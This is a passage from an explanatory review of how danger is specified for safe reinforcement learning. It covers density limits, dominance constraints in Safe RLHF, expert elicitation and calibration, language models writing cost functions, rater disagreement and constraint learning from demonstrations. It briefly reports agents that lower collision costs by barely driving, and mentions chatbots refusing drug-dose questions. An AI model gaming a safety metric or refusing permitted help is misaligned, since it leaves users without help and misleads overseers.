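Zhu and colleagues use the phrase "bag of states" for a summary that records which states appeared in a run but not their order. A stationary distribution also leaves out order. Suppose a second wandering robot leaves an end with probability 0.001 per step and, once in the lane, stays there with probability 0.99 per step. Like the first robot, it spends 1/11 of its time in the lane, so its transport cost is the same. But its visits last 100 steps on average, while the first robot's last one step. If the lane were as hot as a furnace, the second robot might overheat during these longer visits even if the first robot did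 not.

A long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. A robot that crosses the lane once and then parks has the same stationary distribution as one parked at that end from the start. Even infinitely many crossings can leave the average unchanged if they become rare enough. A robot that alternates between the ends, staying for 1 step, then 2, then 3 and so on, matches the target perfectly in the long run, but it crosses the lane about 1,400 times in its first million steps.

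Averages cause similar trouble for methods without a risk distribution. Suppose the designer requires the robot to be in a safe cell for at least 90% of steps on average. The first wandering robot meets this requirement, at 91%, but its chance of avoiding the lane for 100 steps in a row is about 0.003%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) states the general result that meeting the averaged condition is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout with the required probability.

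Limits on expected harm can also allow wide variation between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent gets one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it chooses to go right. If the expected damage may not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About one run in six then has no damage, and about one in six has 10 units or more. If the limit of 5 has to hold with probability 1, the best policy goes left exactly five times in every run. Both policies earn 5 on average, so the stricter limit doesn't lower the average reward in this example, but Wachi and colleagues warn that stricter limits of this kind usually do lower the reward.

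A limit on the expected number of visits to an unsafe set also limits the probability of ever entering it, because that probability is never more than the expected number of visits. The bound is tight when visits are rare. For example, a robot that leaves an end with probability 0.001 is expected to make about 0.10 visits to the lane in 100 steps, and has a 9.5% chance of entering it at all. The first wandering robot is expected to make about 9 visits, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never more than 1.

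Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a humanoid robot. For walking, the limits that defined the safe set included a minimum base height of 0.67 metres and a maximum lean. They wanted to limit the probability that the robot would ever leave the safe set during an episode, but training directly on that probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They instead trained on a summed cost designed to imply the same limit. The robot learned to walk with far fewer violations than under standard training, and eventually earned a similar reward.

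Discounting weakens this guarantee because late violations count for less. Each episode in these experiments lasted 10 seconds, or 500 decisions. By their formula, with γ = 0.99, a limit meant to keep the probability of leaving the safe set below 1% guarantees only that it stays below about 30%. A designer can compensate by tightening the limit, as Mestres and colleagues point out, but must know to do so.

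### Limits instead of targets

Shahrooei and Baheri's 2025 method avoids the coverage problem by dropping the target and steering the agent towards actions with predictable consequences. This uses unpredictability in place of danger, but predictable consequences can still be dangerous. If the forklifts ran on a perfect timetable and hit the robot every time, the lane would be entirely predictable. Shahrooei and Baheri prove that their agent visits risky states less often, but the proof assumes that risky states keep causing large corrections to the agent's value estimates.

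A more direct solution is to keep the idea of controlling where the agent spends its time, but to set limits on it. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose a minimum and a maximum density for each state:

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s).

The density ρ(s) is the state's occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ, so it counts discounted visits instead of shares. In the warehouse, the designer can set the maximum density for the lane to 0 and leave the ends unrestricted. A robot parked at either end then satisfies the limit. The first wandering robot violates it, because with γ = 0.9 and a start at cell 0, its density in the lane is about 0.83.

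Qin and colleagues enforce the limits by adjusting the reward. Each state has a penalty that is subtracted from the reward whenever the agent visits. The penalty rises while the agent's density there is above the maximum and falls, though never below zero, while the density is under the maximum. The 2023 transport update lacked a separate penalty for each state that changes with the agent's behavior.

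Single visits count here, unlike in a long-run average, but later visits count for less. With γ = 0.9, a crossing on the first step adds 0.9 to the density, while a crossing on the fiftieth adds only 0.005. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the agent will stay within the limits during training, and they saw occasional violations in the early iterations.

If the designer sets a positive minimum for both ends of the warehouse, the robot has to cross the lane again, which brings back the old problem. An agent doesn't need to visit every safe place just to stay safe, but some tasks do require coverage. In one of Qin and colleagues' experiments, a simulated drone sprays pesticide on a field, and each region needs a density between two bounds.

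For one hazard, a density limit is equivalent to a cost function that assigns 1 to each visit, with a cap on the total. Density limits are more useful when many states need different limits, since each state would otherwise need its own cost function. In a simulation of electric vehicles in Manhattan, Qin and colleagues limited crowding at the charging stations. Their method kept crowding within those limits, while three methods based on cost functions did not. They rightly argue that using densities saves designers from tuning cost functions, but someone still has to decide how many discounted visits are acceptable.

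Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, use penalties on the occupancy measure instead of hard limits. One of them keeps the agent in a safe set for more than a fraction 1 − δ of its discounted time, with the penalty

−log(share of time in the safe set − (1 − δ)).

The penalty grows without bound as the agent approaches the limit. With δ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a start at cell 0, the penalty is 2.3 for the parked robot and about 4.0 for the first wandering robot. A robot that parks in the lane breaks the limit, so its penalty is infinite. The penalty ranks the three robots correctly, and the robot gains nothing by visiting the other end.

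Another of Zhang and colleagues' penalties covers several known danger areas but depends only on the one where the agent spends the most time. This discourages heavy exposure to any single danger, but it can miss high total exposure. An agent that spends 10% of its time in each of three danger areas gets a lower penalty than one that spends 15% in one area and none in the others. They also allow a penalty for departing from a distribution learned from demonstrations. This again pushes the agent to cover the whole distribution, though the demonstrations at least show that such coverage is possible.

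### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

Expected costs and occupancy shares give rare disasters little weight. A policy that causes a harm of 1,000 once in a thousand runs has the same expected cost as one that causes a harm of 1 every time. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address this for language models in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score its harm, then limits the average harm score. They replace the average with a comparison of all the harm scores against those of a reference policy, the model from which training starts.

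They aim for first-order stochastic dominance. If Q(p) is the cost at percentile p, the new policy should satisfy Q_new(p) ≤ Q_ref(p) at every percentile. For example, its worst 1% of outcomes should be no worse than the reference policy's worst 1%.

Chittepu and colleagues also use optimal transport, but they apply it to costs instead of states, which removes the coverage problem. If both ends of the warehouse have a cost of 0, a robot that uses only one end has the same distribution of costs as a robot that somehow uses both without crossing the lane.

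Dominance is hard to enforce directly, so training uses a substitute. It requires

∫ max(0, Q_ref(p) − Q_new(p)) dp ≥ κ,

where κ is a chosen amount of improvement. The formula adds up the percentiles where the new policy is better and ignores those where it is worse. Suppose every response from the reference costs 20, while 99% of the new policy's responses cost 0 and 1% cost 1,000. The total improvement is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, which easily passes the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worst case is now 50 times as bad.

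They also let the designer give more weight to the high-cost percentiles, but this doesn't necessarily help. If only the worst 5% of responses count, the new policy in this example still shows an average improvement of 16, because four of those five percentage points improved, even though the actual average cost of the worst 5% has risen from 20 to 200. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee requires the ignored part to be small enough, and that it typically approaches zero near the end of training. A designer who cares about disasters should measure how large the ignored part is.

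In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, 55% of the reference policy's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for the tail-weighted version, which weights only the worst responses. The tail-weighted version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which is the trade-off its designer would have wanted. However, the cost model used to judge safety had also supplied the training signal. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests judged by a different model, the tail-weighted version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and lost on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The version that weights all percentiles equally won 38.0% and lost 39.8%.

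## Who supplies the judgement, and how is it obtained?

Shahrooei and Baheri write that domain experts supply the risk distribution, but in their experiment the two researchers supplied it themselves, using a rule of thumb about walls and obstacles. That is reasonable on a small grid where anyone can see the dangers. In a hospital or on a road, the people who know what can go wrong, and those who would get hurt, are often not the person writing the code.

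### Who specifies danger in practice

Engineers mostly specify violations, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting something. Standards bodies define some of these with numerical limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits how much force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. For the specification, volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt, and a committee then decided how to turn their answers into limits.

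Regulators tend to write in broader terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and requires the companies that provide these systems to identify the specific risks. Companies that build language models also write their own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes what the company's models should refuse and how they should handle conflicting instructions.

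Rules like these don't assign a number to every output, so developers pay raters to label examples, and can train a safety model on those labels. A rater who judges whether a borderline reply about medication is harmful defines danger as much as the company that wrote the rule does. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write the cost function.

### What the agent can work out for itself

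People can supply just part of the specification. In Thomas and colleagues' method, for example, the engineer only lists the violations. The algorithm then uses its learned model to simulate up to ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited. If a simulated path reaches a violation, the algorithm treats the agent as stuck there, receiving −C at every step from then on.

C has to be large enough that no reward collected on the way to a violation could make up for it. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a violation always follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues prove that, with an accurate model, the best policy always avoids violations if

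C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any C above about 0.106 is enough. With C just above that threshold, an agent that earns the maximum reward for ten steps and then crashes has a return just below zero, while a safe agent has a return of at least zero. If the crash could come after as many as 100 steps, C would have to exceed 1.73. The algorithm calculates C from the rewards it has seen, so the engineer doesn't have to choose the penalty for a crash.

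When the model has to be learned, the guarantee also requires the model's range of predictions to include what actually happens. Thomas and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models instead of planning for the worst one, which had made the agent too cautious to explore, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. On four simulated robots, that version earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several methods that learn without a model, with a fraction of the violations.

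The engineer had to specify very little in these experiments. A violation meant that the robot fell over or, for the simulated cheetah, that its head touched the ground. Writing that condition doesn't require knowing how a robot balances. But the algorithm only works backwards from the violations the engineer lists, so if the engineer forgets that the robot can also burn out a motor, better predictions won't correct the omission.

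### Asking experts

This approach needs enough experience to learn a model. When accidents are rare or experiments are dangerous, somebody has to estimate how often a state leads to harm. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting these estimates from experts in a form others can check.

A sensible first step is a hazard analysis, which gives the experts something definite to estimate. For the cleaning robot, an analyst using STPA, the method described earlier, would list losses such as an injured person or a broken robot, and then hazards such as a wheel over the edge of the top step. The analyst would then look for control actions that could cause the hazard, such as driving forward when the robot should stop, or braking too late.

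The questions need answers that somebody could observe, at least in principle. One such question is "If this robot visits the top square 1,000 times, how many visits will end in a fall?" Asking how safe the top of the stairs is, from 0 to 1, doesn't work because that question has no true answer. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise describing a thought experiment that would settle the question.

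This is awkward for risk distributions, because their entries aren't estimates of anything observable. If an expert gives the top of the stairs a probability of 0.10, no experiment can show that the right answer was 0.05. An expert can estimate falls per visit, but somebody has to decide how much time a robot should spend on a square with that rate of falls. The estimate can also go out of date, since training changes how the robot behaves there.

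Next, the expert gives a range as well as a best guess, often by stating the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. An expert who answers 2, 10 and 40 falls thinks there is a 5% chance of fewer than 2 and a 5% chance of more than 40. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.

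Getting these judgements from experts takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes an IDEA study with nine cybersecurity experts. A single model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates and give reasons for them. Four numbers for every square of a 15 × 15 grid would come to 900 per expert, not counting the transport costs.

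### Testing the experts

Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, also tests the experts. Besides the real questions, they answer calibration questions from their field, which *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes as closely related questions whose answers the study team already knows or will learn during the study. For the staircase, these might be about the fall rates of older robots in buildings with good records.

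If an expert's percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the observed shares s₁ to s₄. With n questions, the accuracy score is

Pr(χ² > 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

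Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, respectively. The score is about 0.68. A second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The second score is only about 0.002, because six true answers fell outside ranges that should have held about nine of the ten.

The model weights each expert by their accuracy multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Even if the second expert were three times as informative, the first would get over 99% of the weight. The model gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

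The Sheffield elicitation framework, or SHELF, relies on discussion instead. Experts first make their own judgements, then a facilitator leads a discussion of their differences. The group agrees on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes this as consensus through guided interaction. Discussion is good at revealing that two experts answered different questions, perhaps because only one of them imagined a wet floor. It can also let the most senior person's view prevail, which the facilitator is there to prevent.

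*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study that used Cooke's method, criticises committees and similar procedures for forcing agreement. The IDEA protocol is a compromise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts held a discussion to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, and the researchers handled the remaining differences by combining the estimates mathematically. This seems the better choice for judging danger, because the designer should know if one expert still thinks the stairs are deadly after hearing everyone else.

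### How accurate are experts?

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered calibration questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, which should happen to only about 5% of accurate experts. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 forecasts from the same studies and found far too many true answers in the extreme tails of the experts' distributions, so the usual mistake was overconfidence. In safety work, this means that experts usually underestimate how bad the bad cases can be.

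Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. Experts' performance on calibration questions is a better guide to how well they will forecast. When Cooke and colleagues set experts' weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies.

That figure needs some care, partly because Cooke invented the method and partly because the combined score rewards narrow ranges as well as accuracy. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less accurate on average than the equal-weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. A designer worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that come from equal weights.

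Researchers also disagree about whether ten or so questions are enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just noise by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

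Some experts are better than others, but a short test may still pick the wrong ones. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated each expert's weight after leaving out three questions at a time. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100%.

Subject experts can also be wrong about how soon a danger will arrive. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. According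 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model could already do so.

People with unusually good forecasting records, known as superforecasters, may be better at some of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines predictions about a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. This is only one trial, and forecasters still need someone with subject knowledge to notice the hazard and write the question.

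### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts each write a risk distribution over three states. The first thinks an agent should never enter the third state, while the second considers it fairly safe.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second expert | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |

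Neither expert supports the average. An agent that matched it would spend a fifth of its time in a state that one expert considers off limits.

For the geometric mean, the designer multiplies the two probabilities for each state and takes the square root. This gives 0.447, 0.316 and 0, and dividing each by their sum, 0.763, gives the bottom row. The first expert's zero makes the third state's probability zero, whatever the second expert thinks. If the first expert had written (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) instead, the third state would have received about 0.08. An expert might not think much about the difference between 0 and 0.01, but it changes the geometric mean by nearly eight percentage points and the average by only half a point.

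Whether such a veto is desirable depends on what zero means. In a risk distribution, zero means "never go there", so the geometric mean lets any expert rule out a state. If the experts had instead estimated probabilities of harm, zero would mean "perfectly safe", and one careless expert could overrule everyone who had spotted a danger. The name "risk distribution" is misleading and makes the two meanings easy to confuse.

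Cooke and colleagues warn against another common method, averaging the experts' percentiles. If one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original and overlaps with neither. For states along a line, averaging percentiles gives the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the lowest total transport cost to the experts' distributions, using squared distance. It would be a natural choice for a designer who already uses optimal transport. In the three-cell warehouse, if one expert put all the probability on the left end and the other on the right, the barycentre would put it all in the forklift lane.

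Averaging best guesses has similar problems. In one study that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. Combining their full distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that errors in expert point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. Simulations in the same paper show that averages of such numbers may never converge, so adding experts may not help.

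Calibration scores could replace the equal weights in the average, but they only measure accuracy on factual questions. If two experts agree on how often the robot will fall but disagree about how bad a fall is, the scores don't help in choosing between their distributions.

### Estimates from people with something at stake

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

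The estimates for the main engines were just as far apart. NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. The estimates for the solid-fuel boosters could also be checked against nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Officials replied that a crewed vehicle had to be far more reliable than that, but this gave no evidence that the shuttle met the requirement. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the crew.

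Incentives may not fully explain the gap. Feynman suggested that managers might have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figures because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Calibration questions would have been useful because they expose a bad estimator whatever the motive.

Proper scoring rules are the standard way to encourage honesty. They score experts' forecasts against the outcome, and experts expect the best score if they report what they really believe. But Nane and Cooke point out that a rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. A scoring rule also can't do much if the expert has more to gain from a launch going ahead than from a good score.

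In a risk distribution, some of this bias would cancel out. A manager who raised every state's safety value by the same factor wouldn't change the target, because the values are divided by their total. But the bias cancels only because a risk distribution can't show whether the whole job is too dangerous, which was the question NASA faced. A manager who wanted more cleaning done could still raise the safety value of the top of the stairs, or lower λ, the weight on the safety penalty.

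### Asking a language model

In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe their method as the first to use a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. They give the model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost functions. The model writes several candidates, and people add some imperfect ones of their own. After a syntax check, a human reviewer rejects any candidate that clearly contradicts the requirement.

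Each remaining candidate is used to train an agent for a short time. The language model also writes the function that scores these agents, and the scores become the weights in a combined cost function. The language model then uses the combined function to write the next round of candidates.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding fixed hazard areas. Reinforcement learning without constraints led to 0.22 hazard exposures per episode, compared with 0 to 0.039 for four versions of their method. This is a good result, but on one easy task with three random seeds. The language model also wrote both the cost function and the test that selected it, so a misunderstanding of the requirement could affect both. The researchers say the model often overlooks requirements because prompts are incomplete, so they kept the human reviewer.

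*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reviewer with data, training its agent on recordings that contain no violations. A language model turns a written safety constraint into a cost function, with instructions to be more cautious than the constraint and also mark nearby states as unsafe.

A candidate cost function must flag every recorded unsafe example, of which there are up to 100. The share of safe data it flags must also fall within a set range, since otherwise a function that called everything unsafe would pass. If a candidate fails, the language model receives the results and generates another candidate.

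Adding this method to an existing algorithm raised the number of simulated tasks that met the safety limit from 0 to 15 out of 17. The extra caution lowered the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the checks against data.

The 100 unsafe examples are therefore an important part of the specification, and somebody has to collect and label them. They're also a fairly weak test. If they were a random sample of unsafe states, a cost function that missed 1% of such states would still pass on its first attempt 37% of the time. The test wouldn't cover any kind of danger missing from the examples.

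Language models can also get the basic facts of a task wrong. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a language model turned written descriptions of control problems into code, and in one case it put the obstacles in the wrong places. A second language model caught the mistake, but the researchers ran the faulty code anyway to illustrate the danger, and it produced an incorrect path. The next step computes a controller from a formal description. Even if that step is flawless, the controller can avoid the wrong obstacles because the description is wrong.

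Another approach has a model judge danger from images instead of using code. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used the model CLIP to measure how well images matched sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They gave the driving agent a bonus when the image matched descriptions of good driving, and matches with descriptions of danger could raise the penalty for collisions.

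With CLIP, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three driving settings but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from cars that barely drove, since 28.6% of episodes had no collision cost but a very low return, compared with 5.2% without CLIP. In a separate racing simulation, the danger score had almost no effect on the penalty, and none of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, so a sentence about an imminent crash evidently doesn't guarantee a score that detects one.

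Researchers have also used language models in place of a panel of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists them as an option alongside domain experts and forecasters, because human experts are scarce and expensive. It cites recent findings, which it calls promising, that simulated experts' estimates correlate strongly with those of human experts or with known answers. But estimates can correlate perfectly with the truth and still always be ten times too low. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

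Cooke's exam works for language models too. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that calibration questions could identify unreliable models in a panel, and that Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness. But models trained on mostly the same text probably share many mistakes, so ten models may provide much less independent evidence than ten people.

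### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Calibration questions cannot settle whether an insult in a chatbot's reply is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study how raters disagree about such judgements. More than a hundred US raters judged each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and the raters for a larger set of conversations included people from India. The dataset records every rating along with the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, whereas many safety datasets keep only one label per example.

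A single label can hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 100 people rate a conversation that contains jokes about a group, and 30 of the raters belong to that group. If 80% of those 30 and 20% of the others call the conversation unsafe, there are 24 + 14 = 38 votes for "unsafe", and the majority label is "safe". A safety model trained on that label would learn nothing about the group's objection.

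In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected many ratings of generated images for each of 1,000 prompts. They similarly found that demographic groups disagreed about how harmful the images were, and that the size of the disagreement depended on the context. It is therefore hard to correct for a missing group by adding a fixed adjustment to everyone else's ratings. Demographic averages are also crude, because people within a group disagree too, and some disagreement comes only from inattention or vague instructions.

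One proposal is to let the people exposed to a risk define it. They bear the losses and often know about harms that a designer would miss. The engineer who programs the cleaning robot may count only the robot's falls, while a resident with poor eyesight may worry more about tripping over it in a dark hallway. The force limits for industrial robots partly follow this approach, because they draw on volunteers' reports of when the pressure hurt.

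But exposure doesn't make someone good at predicting accidents. The same resident may fear the robot near the stairs but not notice the slippery film it leaves on the floor. People may also accept a danger because they are afraid to object. A warehouse worker, for example, may fear losing the job. And exposed people can want opposite things. A chatbot that refuses to discuss drug doses may protect one user but leave another without information they urgently need.

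The case for letting exposed people decide is therefore strongest on which outcomes count as losses and how bad they are. Experts, forecasters or a learned model can then estimate how often each state leads to those outcomes. A cost function lets the exposed people set the cost of a fall while the experts estimate its probability. With a risk distribution, the two groups would have to agree on a single number for each state.

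## Can the risk assignment be learned instead of written down?

Many people can avoid or recognise a danger that they couldn't turn into a formula, as when an experienced cleaner keeps back from the top of the stairs. Researchers have therefore tried to learn risk assignments from what experts do, from people's judgements of recorded behaviour, and from the learning agent's own uncertainty. None of these sources fully determines the risk assignment, so the designer has to fill in the rest with assumptions.

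### What experts avoid

The simplest way to learn a risk distribution would be to record how much time experts spend in each state, but that time depends on where the work is as well as on which states are safe. A cleaner may spend a quarter of the day at the top of the stairs because the dirt is there, and no time in an empty cupboard that is safe.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to separate the constraints from the reward by assuming that the reward is already known. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the learner finds the best policy under its current constraints and compares it with the expert's demonstrations. The learner then forbids something that its policy does and the expert doesn't, and repeats the process until the policy matches the demonstrations.

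Suppose an expert wants to reach the far end of a building quickly. The only short route goes through rooms A, B and C, but the expert takes a long corridor instead. If the learner is given the expert's goal, the detour is evidence that at least one of the three rooms is forbidden, but it doesn't show which. Forbidding any one room, any two, or all three would explain the detour, which makes seven possibilities. If ten more rooms lie off both routes, each could be forbidden or allowed without changing the expert's path, so 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 sets of forbidden rooms fit the same behaviour.

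The usual remedy, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is to look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. In the building, the learner would forbid one room, but nothing determines which one. If the hazard is in room A and the learner forbids room C, it will copy the expert perfectly on this trip but may walk into room A on the next.

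The opposite choice is to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that constraint learning typically does this. They narrow the constraints by using demonstrations of several tasks. If the expert empties the bins in rooms A and B the next day, only room C can still be the reason for the detour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) also pools tasks, and its method can guarantee that every state it marks as unsafe is truly unsafe, though it may miss others.

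The method depends heavily on the assumption that the reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, which have rewards of 0 and 2. The expert chooses somewhat randomly and would take the better action about 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps it at 75%. With the same rule, the expert would behave the same way if the better action's reward were 300. An expert with no safety rule would also take the better action 75% of the time if its reward were about 1.1. Someone who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether a rule is limiting the expert or the reward is just smaller.

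Experts also make mistakes and act out of habit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that if the demonstrations are suboptimal, its method would find other constraints that make them look optimal. If the expert took the corridor to chat with a colleague, the learner would put a hazard in one of the rooms.

### Ten thousand safe demonstrations

Demonstrations rarely include accidents, and *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows how much this can matter. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is unknown, so the learner estimates it from the demonstrations as a weighted sum of state features.

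Zhou and Li used an 8 × 8 grid with a few unsafe squares, where the agent had a 20% chance of moving randomly at each step. The expert's own policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe square, although an unselected sample should have contained roughly 2,500 that entered one.

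The learner correctly inferred that the goal was valuable. But it gave the unsafe squares about the same reward as the squares around them, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one. The expert had avoided the unsafe squares but also many ordinary ones, so its behavior gave the learner no basis for distinguishing them.

Zhou and Li solve this by adding a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of reaching an unsafe square under a given policy. If the probability is above a chosen limit, the program returns paths that lead to unsafe squares, and the learner uses them as negative examples. With a limit of 20%, the learned policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe square. With a limit of 5%, the chance was 4.2%, far lower than the expert's.

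The features could evidently represent the danger once the learner had examples of it. But the designer has to write the list of unsafe squares that the model checker needs. The agent learned how to do the task from the demonstrations, while its knowledge of the danger came from that list.

### Forty human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the constraints at all. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward r and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

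φ(s) r + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s).

With a task reward of 1, a state with φ = 0.9 is worth about 0.89, and a state with φ = 0.1 is worth about −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above the most similar demonstrated one. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, but this is presumably a slip.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety Gymnasium, where a simulated robot has to avoid obstacles or boundaries. The robot is rewarded mainly for getting closer to its target, and the cost is the number of safety violations. They compared SafeQIL with SAC, a standard algorithm that optimizes reward without any safety constraint.

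| Task | Human return / cost | SAC return / cost | SafeQIL return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 11.39 / 0 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 5.27 / 34.22 |
| Circle | 24.28 / 0 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 27.06 / 29.28 |
| Button | 14.11 / 0 | 19.49 / 299.27 | −3.81 / 70.11 |
| Push | 7.46 / 0 | 1.50 / 245.36 | −0.62 / 57.20 |

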